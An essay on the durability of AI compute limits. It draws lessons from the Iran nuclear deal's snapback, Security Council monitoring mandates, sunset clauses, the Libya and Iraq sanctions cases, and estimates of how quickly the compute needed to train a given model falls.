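*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a compute limit might end and quotes the rules on leaving a treaty in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 56, a member cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 lets a member cite a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw as grounds for leaving, but only if the old circumstances were essential to its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Finke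 finds it hard to predict which events would qualify, but thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

### A reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the training run from theft, who held the finished model and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report their location and capacity.

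Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in a document that also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders. He did not need a vote and gave no advance notice. Grok-3, probably the first released model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, came out four weeks later.

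A finished regulation would have been slightly harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before repealing one. But a regulation issued in Biden's last months would still have been vulnerable, because Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majorities if the President agrees. A President cannot directly repeal a state law, such as the California statute on frontier developers that adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶ in September 2025.

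### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had far more support abroad than Biden's order, but hardly more protection in Washington. Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium, and in return the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU lifted sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231.

President Obama treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, where it had no chance of getting the 67 votes it needed. Congress had passed a law that let it vote to disapprove the deal, but only 58 senators supported doing so, two short of the number needed to force a vote. Months earlier, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next President could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

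President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. The United States restored all its sanctions by November. Iran waited a year after the withdrawal before it began to exceed the limits. Security Council Resolution 2231 offered little protection because lawyers disputed whether it obliged the United States to stay in the deal, and the United States could have vetoed any penalty for leaving.

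Senate approval might not have saved the deal either. In 2019 Trump withdrew from a missile treaty that the Senate had approved with 93 votes.

### Snapback and the reverse veto

The negotiators had thought more about the possibility of Iran breaking the deal. They expected Russia to veto any new sanctions, so they made the old ones return automatically. They did this using a feature of the Council's voting rules that the international lawyer David Caron had criticised in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

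If the Council imposes sanctions without an end date, lifting them takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Caron called this the reverse veto. It allows one government to keep a measure in force after all the others have turned against it, as the United States could with the sanctions on Iraq. Caron feared this would damage the Council's legitimacy, and suggested that resolutions could include their own voting rule for ending a measure, so that a single permanent member could not block the decision. A time limit also removes the problem, because the members who want to keep the measure then have to win a vote to extend it.

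Under Resolution 2231, snapback worked in three steps:

1. A participant in the deal notified the Council that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto it.
3. If the Council adopted nothing, the earlier sanctions came back.

The option to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The United States tried to use this option in August 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant in the nuclear deal because it had left.

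Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. In September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other things.

Russia and China do not accept that snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran. Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports the Russian ambassador's view that snapback never took effect and the old resolutions never returned. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that both governments think the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

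The resolution's text favours the Europeans, who had never left the deal and waited the full 30 days. Russia and China answer that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. No court is likely to settle the question, and Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, can go on acting as if the sanctions did not exist.

The dispute has since paralysed the committee meant to oversee the sanctions. The National reports that by September 2026 the committee still had no chair for the year, and that in April Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. On 10 September, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the committee, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).

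On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, which had 11 votes in favour. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, describes this as the end of independent monitoring of the sanctions. The British ambassador insisted that the sanctions themselves still bound every UN member.

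Russia and China also voted against holding a Council meeting on the subject on 27 October. The meeting went ahead by 11 votes to 2, because permanent members can't veto procedural decisions. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA told the Council his inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. In a letter to the UN on 2 December, Iran said that Resolution 2231 had expired and that neither the Secretary-General nor the IAEA had any legal basis for reporting under it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

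### Monitors with shorter mandates than the sanctions

The Council had already lost a monitoring panel in the same way. From 2009 a panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate the Council renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted to renew the mandate and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

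The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia could not end them by blocking a renewal. It had asked the other Security Council members to make the sanctions renewable each year, like the monitoring, and they had refused. Any permanent member can veto a repeal of the sanctions, but any one of them could also end the monitoring by blocking a single renewal.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team of their own in October 2024. NDTV mentions the possibility of a similar team for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and the accused can more easily dismiss its findings as those of hostile governments.

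A compute limit with a permanent threshold and inspectors whose mandate must be renewed every year would have the same problem. A government that wanted to train in secret could block the renewal while the threshold continued to restrain everyone who obeyed it. The inspectors' mandate should therefore last at least as long as the limit they check.

### What happened to permanent and temporary commitments

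A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature or the members renew it. It gives them a regular chance to reconsider, and it can make sceptics more willing to agree to the power. Sunset clauses vary widely in how much they restrain governments in practice.

Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which the government used to collect the phone records of most Americans, expired in March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a renewal that year but never reconciled the two versions.

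The main American law on export controls expired in 1994, and Congress did not permanently replace it until 2018. Presidents kept the controls in force for most of that time under IEEPA, the emergency law they use for sanctions. A sunset clause in a compute statute might likewise do little to stop a President who wanted to keep restricting chip exports. It would do more to free American developers from compute limits, because IEEPA is much less useful against them.

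Renewal also lets reluctant members demand concessions in return for their votes. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia last six months at a time, and all 27 governments have to agree to extend them. In January 2025 Hungary held up a renewal until it received assurances about its energy supplies. In December 2025 the EU used a different legal basis to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen indefinitely, so that the freeze no longer needed Hungary's vote every six months.

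The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required its members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests and to pursue disarmament.

Once the NPT became permanent, the states without nuclear weapons lost their main source of leverage, which was the threat to let it lapse. The nuclear test ban has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Developing countries that remember this would probably be wary of a permanent compute limit that relied on promises to share AI's benefits later.

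New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension two days before the treaty would have expired in 2021. President Biden did not need another Senate vote, because senators had approved the option along with the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and later offered to respect the limits for a year after they expired, but the two sides reached no formal agreement. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again, so a replacement would need new negotiations and a new Senate vote.

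The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, and each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. This is some evidence that permanent treaties last longer, though three treaties are too few to prove much. Both ended when the United States withdrew. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF limits either. With a permanent treaty, supporters don't have to win a new vote every few years, but a great power can still leave if it changes its mind.

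### Conditions for lifting a compute limit

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, or groups of agreements, and found none that stated conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most explain only how one member can leave. This gap matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because most advocates of a compute limit want to lift it once training is safe.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave each member and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed time limit does well on verification and precedent, but the date may be unrelated to whether AI is safe by then. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend its last months preparing. A company could lawfully use 100,000 H100s to answer customers' questions until the final day, then start a training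 run that passes 10²⁶ FLOP within about a month.

Progress in safety research would track the danger better but is hard to define. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Members who had agreed to lift a limit after the first result would have lifted it too early.

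Some conditions for lifting the limit would let a single party keep it in place. If members agreed to lift it after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could stage an accident. If lifting it depended on a joint global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in place by refusing to join, which would give it something very like a reverse veto.

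Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice.

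The notice period is based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, about four months. Finke wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Nearly three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements had a longer notice period, and the MIRI draft requires a year.

Finke's proposal is vulnerable to a member that wants to resume training. Such a government could reject every condition the organisation proposed, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to pass. Finke suggests that agreement among only some members might be enough to move to the next phase. That would help if a smaller member were holding out, but it would do little if the holdout were the United States or China, because a limit that excluded either country would leave much of the world's compute uncovered.

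### Renewal every three years or repeal by consensus

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap. They could have it lapse every three years unless both renew it, or have it continue until both agree to end it. Adding an exit clause to the second option would largely undo it, because either country could then leave without the other's consent.

| Rule | Who can end the cap | How long it binds an unwilling government |
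|---|---|---|
| Lapses after three years unless both renew | Either one, at each renewal | Up to three years |
| Continues until both agree to end it | Only both together | Indefinitely |
| As above, but either may leave on four months' notice | Either one, at any time | Four months |

A cap that lapses unless both governments renew it can be much less likely to survive than one that continues unless both agree to end it, even if the governments' views are the same. Suppose that every three years each government has a 90% chance of wanting to keep the cap, independently of the other and of its own earlier views. If both must agree to renew, the cap has an 81% chance of surviving each renewal and about a 53% chance of surviving three. If both must agree to end it, the chance of that is 1% each time, and the cap has a 97% chance of surviving nine years. Real governments would influence each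 other, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the two rules would remain.

Under the three-year rule, every American President who served a full term would face at least one renewal. The President could let the cap expire without breaking a promise, or demand a concession for keeping it. China could do the same. Lobbyists could also plan around each renewal, and developers would have reason to buy chips in case the cap was not renewed.

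If repeal requires consensus, one government could block it to keep the cap in place for its own advantage. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so China might want to hold the United States to a low cap long after researchers had learned to train larger models safely. The United States could do the same to China if China ever took the lead. However, the cap would hold either country back only as long as that country obeyed the treaty. A government with its own chips and nuclear weapons could break the cap, and Article XII of the MIRI draft allows force in case one does.

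If the Security Council banned chip sales to a country and set no end date, any permanent member could keep the ban in force by vetoing its repeal, and a smaller state without its own chip industry could do little about it. A time limit on sanctions would therefore protect the states most likely to face them. But it would also let a permanent member friendly to the target end the sanctions by vetoing the first renewal.

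The members could also agree that the cap would triple, rather than lapse, each time they failed to renew it. Starting at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three failed renewals, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. One government could then loosen the cap but not abolish it at once, and neither could hold the other to the original level forever. The members would still need to track improvements in training methods, because after nine years a developer could probably get much more out of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP than OpenAI did in 2023.

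## How enforcement loses support after it has been authorised

A compute limit can lose support long before it expires. Governments may stop looking for hidden chips, courts may refuse to freeze a developer's accounts, and states whose votes the enforcer needs again may not trust it a second time. Most of the evidence comes from sanctions, military mandates and arms control. Better training methods would create a further problem specific to compute, because the same limit would have to cover owners with fewer and fewer chips.

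### Libya and the stretched mandate

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973. It let states use "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

Air strikes stopped the advance within days. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote in a joint article that their mandate did not include removing Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing for another six months. In October its aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy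 of regime change.

On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, although it neither imposed sanctions nor authorised force. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia had other reasons to protect Syria, which bought its weapons and hosted its navy. The abstentions of India, Brazil and South Africa are better evidence of lost trust, because those countries had less at stake in Syria and South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973, which authorised force in Libya.

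The sponsors of the next Syria resolution, in February 2012, stated in the text that it did not authorise force. India and South Africa voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it, as they had the previous one. Brazil had proposed that the Council monitor how states carry out a mandate to protect civilians. Western governments showed little interest, and the Council never adopted such a procedure.

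The UN Security Council authorised force again after the 2011 intervention in Libya, for example in Mali in December 2012, but Mali's government had asked for help. A mandate to close a data centre would usually go against the host government's wishes, and the Libyan intervention made such mandates harder to get. The end point would at least be clearer than in Libya, because inspectors can confirm that a building has shut down. But the states enforcing the mandate would be tempted to go on to close the country's other data centres and its chip factories.

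Using a mandate beyond its original purpose does more damage to international authorisation than to national authorisation, because the enforcer will need the same governments' votes again. Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force was aimed at those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but American Presidents have used it against groups that did not exist at the time, without needing a new vote.

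### Iraq and harm to bystanders

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. After the war it decided to keep the embargo until Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The reverse veto then allowed the United States and Britain to prevent the embargo from being lifted. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that compliance on weapons would not be enough to get the sanctions lifted, which left the Iraqi government with little reason to comply.

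Iraq depended on selling oil and importing food, so the embargo hurt ordinary people badly. In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, published a survey showing that child mortality in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 to 131 deaths per 1,000 births in a decade. Unicef estimated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

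Surveys after 2003 found no such rise. In a 2017 article in *BMJ Global Health*, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 survey, which its officials had helped carry out. But opponents of the sanctions had cited the figure for years, and Iraqis were suffering enough to make it believable. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. Russian and French planes began flying to Baghdad again, and Syria imported Iraqi oil outside UN control.

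The main remedy was the oil-for-food programme, which from December 1996 let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The programme reduced the harm, and food rations rose substantially, but it later became a scandal. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that Iraq's government had extracted about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies that took part. In May 2002 the Council also narrowed the embargo to goods with possible military uses, but the invasion came ten months later, before it was clear whether this would restore support.

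An embargo on AI chips would hurt far fewer people than an embargo on nearly everything, like the one on Iraq, but Barnett expects the visible losses from restraint to grow as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. A government under a compute limit could claim that patients were dying because the limit had delayed a new drug, and outsiders would find that claim even harder to check than claims about child mortality in Iraq.

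The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and its technical staff could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions respond to the fair complaint that a limit blocks beneficial uses of AI, but a developer could disguise a prohibited run as medical research. The enforcer would also need independent figures on the harm its limit caused, ideally before its opponents published theirs.

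Harm to civilians threatens international authorisation more than national authorisation. Iraqis could not vote out the governments that maintained the UN embargo on their country. Other governments could not legally change the embargo if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the change, so some of them evaded it. Citizens harmed by a national limit could at least press their own legislature to amend it.

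### Targets without a hearing

After Iraq, the Council mostly replaced broad embargoes with sanctions on named people, companies and goods. These spare bystanders, but the Council has to choose the right targets. In October 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and every UN member had to freeze his assets. The committee did not show him its evidence, and no international court could review the decision.

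The EU carried out the freeze through its own regulation. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled that regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had been unable to answer the case against him. The judgment meant that EU countries could not carry out such a listing without a fair procedure, although the court did not rule on the Council's resolution. The court gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again and won the final appeal in 2013.

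In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. At first the ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012 after such a review, and in the following decade it never overruled a recommendation for removal. This process worked well for that list, which now also covers Islamic State, but people on the Council's other lists have much weaker protection.

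A developer accused of exceeding a compute limit could complain, as Kadi did, that it cannot see the evidence against it, because that evidence might be intercepted messages or secret satellite images. From the start, the Council could appoint a reviewer with access to such evidence. A training run may take only a month, so the reviewer would have to let inspectors halt the run first and then hear the developer quickly.

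National law usually gives the targets of enforcement a better hearing than international law does, even when they are foreign. In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. In March a federal judge suspended the ban because the evidence was weak. It included an award that the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. The department agreed to drop the listing in May. Internationally authorised enforcement is therefore more open to the objection that its targets had no fair hearing, and the challenge may come from the national courts that are supposed to carry it out.

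### Rules that spare the strong

The NPT lets the five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons, because each had tested one before 1967. All other parties to the treaty must renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

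The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because of American and Russian cuts. But none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has set a date for giving up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but resentment among members has made it harder to give inspectors new powers. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives them wider access to undeclared sites. Most states accepted it, but Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own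 disarmament. A compute limit would probably need its inspectors' powers extended several times, so it would be much more vulnerable to such refusals.

The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in that its ceiling for new training runs also applies to the United States and China. But developers could keep using their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that Scher and colleagues count as trained above the ceiling by mid-2025, while other countries could no longer train equivalents. The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, which Scher and colleagues admit could weaken the agreement if members thought it unfair. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the NPT offers help with civilian nuclear power, but this may persuade only countries that want AI services and not those that want an AI industry.

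Unequal rules mainly threaten international authorisation, because a national statute can bind all of a country's companies equally. But a statute that exempted the armed forces and their contractors would also raise the objection that its rules were unequal.

### Export licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, saying it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export controls. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of certain chips to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

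The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet issued a rule for collecting the money. Chinese authorities were also discouraging companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the administration changed the payment into an import tariff, which avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes. The government would collect the tariff when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States for testing before going to China. Congress has not passed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let it block some of these licences.

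Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the controls were justified by the claim that the chips endangered national security, and a payment does not make a chip less dangerous. Chinese officials could conclude that the security argument was a pretext. The Dutch and Japanese governments, which restricted their own companies' sales to China partly at American request, could reasonably ask why they should keep giving up revenue.

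National powers are easier to divert in this way because one government controls them, but international inspections can be diverted too. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. The Council replaced the inspectorate with one whose staff worked for the UN rather than their own governments. Iraq admitted the new inspectors in November 2002, though under threat of invasion. The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft would raise the same suspicion of spying.

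### When nothing goes wrong

If a compute limit worked, years might pass without an AI catastrophe, and people tend to give up precautions in such periods. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in the United States jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually returned to its earlier level, although the risk of flooding remained.

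Voters seem to undervalue prevention too. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. Voters rewarded the President's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

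These studies apply only loosely to a compute limit. Floods recur, which reminds people why they wanted insurance, but the first AI catastrophe might be too severe for anyone to learn from. Smaller incidents may still serve as reminders, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

Courts can also treat a safeguard's success as a reason to end it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some American states, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that selected those states, partly because black voter registration and turnout had risen so much. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Congress had made the formula easier to attack by renewing it in 2006 without updating its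 data, which dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

One remedy is to make a precaution compulsory. US federal law has required flood insurance for many mortgaged homes in high-risk areas since 1973, and RAND researchers estimated in 2006 that 75% to 80% of the affected homeowners complied. The requirement worked fairly well, but a legislature can repeal a requirement if voters no longer see a reason for it.

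New evidence of danger would do more to sustain support. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained with compute between its monitoring threshold and its ceiling. These tests could show whether smaller training runs were producing abilities that once required very large ones. The tests would persuade sceptics only if the enforcer also published reassuring results. If the results stayed reassuring for many years, a fall in support might be justified.

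Fading public concern threatens national authorisation more than it threatens a treaty without an end date, because legislators face elections every few years and must keep funding inspectors. Such a treaty can stay legally in force after the public loses interest, even if enforcement weakens.

### A limit that reaches smaller owners

Improvements in training methods reduce the compute needed to train a model with a given ability, which is a problem for compute limits that the other cases do not have. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and that amount falls by a constant factor *g* each year. It will reach a hundredth of that, 10²² FLOP, after ln 100 / ln *g* years, which is about 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and about 2.6 years if *g* is 6.

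The MIRI draft would leave a set of 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at half their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, these chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about fifteen days to perform 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate half those times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. A single H100, which cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in less than eight months.

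To keep the four-year barrier, the enforcer would have to shrink the permitted group of chips as fast as training needs fell. If those needs fell threefold a year, the allowance would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. If they fell sixfold a year, the allowance would be less than one within two years.

Cheaper hardware adds to the pressure on enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the computing power needed for training, this would cut the cost of the same result almost fourfold each year.

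There are also many more small sites than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If the threshold kept falling, a law that a legislature had passed to restrain a few dozen AI developers would apply to universities, hospitals and small companies, and eventually to people with a single chip. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

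Lowering the compute threshold puts national authorisation at more risk than international authorisation, because the newly affected owners are voters and often have constitutional protection against searches. An international body could lower the threshold, but national officials would have to enter the buildings. A legislature could prepare by letting the threshold fall as measured training efficiency improves, down to a minimum that only a new vote could lower. Voters would then know from the start how far the law might reach.

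### How fast training needs fall

The threefold rate comes from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, using models from 2023 to 2025 and counting improvements made after the main training run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought the cost of reaching a given benchmark score could plausibly be falling about that fast, but that the estimate overstated progress in training methods.

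*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency gains into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Its main source measures how fast models become cheaper to run, which may differ from how fast they become cheaper to train.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
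| Pooled estimate, low end | 1.5-fold | 11 |
| Pooled estimate, centre | 2.5-fold | 5 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Safety report, high end | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Models from 2023–2025, low end | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Models from 2023–2025, high end | 60-fold | 1.1 |

Researchers disagree so much partly because they have few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much more capable models become each year with the same amount of training compute, and its highest result was 16 times its lowest.

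In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether a single rate of algorithmic progress applies to both large and small training runs. They trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. Combining their results with other improvements reported in the literature, they estimate that small runs became less than 100 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues found overall.

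They attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more compute in larger runs. These are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. If efficiency at small scale improved less than 100-fold in eleven years, the 100-fold fall in the example would take more than eleven years instead of about four.

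This objection to the calculation is serious but not conclusive, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and a run of 10²² FLOP would usually train a far larger one. The rate for an owner of 16 H100s is probably between the two estimates. The result also suggests that a cap would itself slow the fall, because developers limited to smaller runs would miss improvements that help only in larger ones.

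### Restricting research as well

Supporters of a strict limit reply that governments can slow the fall in the compute needed for training by restricting research. The MIRI draft would restrict work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. If such rules slowed the yearly fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold, it would take more than eight years for 10²² FLOP to be enough. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

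In Tadepalli's model, AI research can speed itself up without more chips or people only if models become more efficient fast enough. His central estimate is that cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent this, though he stresses how uncertain the estimate is. Regulators would still need a way to measure and reduce that return.

Research restrictions could lose support faster than the compute limit they protect. Under the MIRI draft, members would have to stop anyone on their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor their employment, and auditors from both countries could work inside AI organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. The small number makes the rules more practical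 to enforce, but the enforcer would also need these same people to report violations.

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face stronger free speech objections than a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Whether the Act is constitutional is still unsettled. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

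The restrictions might also miss part of the problem. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may explain most of the improvement usually credited to algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore includes data selection and generation among its controlled methods, but much of that work looks like ordinary data cleaning. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do research themselves.

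Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly equal to two years of average progress. A similar discovery under a compute limit could force the enforcer to lower its thresholds before the public understood why. Under the MIRI draft, such an emergency change would soon lapse if either the United States or China refused to confirm it.

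### Losing support and losing the ability to enforce

Support and the physical ability to enforce can disappear separately. Governments may still know where the chips are when their voters have tired of the limit. Or everyone may still want the limit when a dangerous model needs only one consumer graphics card. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett treats these as different problems and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

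| Problem | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| States refuse inspections, or will not enforce the rules | Yes |
| AI companies gain too much political influence | Yes |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Training methods become much more efficient | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

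The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. But they suggest why even a temporary loss of support could be serious. He lists refusal of inspections as a possible direct cause of two other failures, the collapse of research restrictions and the training of a dangerous model.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open. For now he recommends fairly mild steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. An enforcer could misuse the same reasoning to keep a harsh limit after most people had turned against it, by arguing that any pause in enforcement might be irreversible. Without their support, the enforcer would have to rely more on force.

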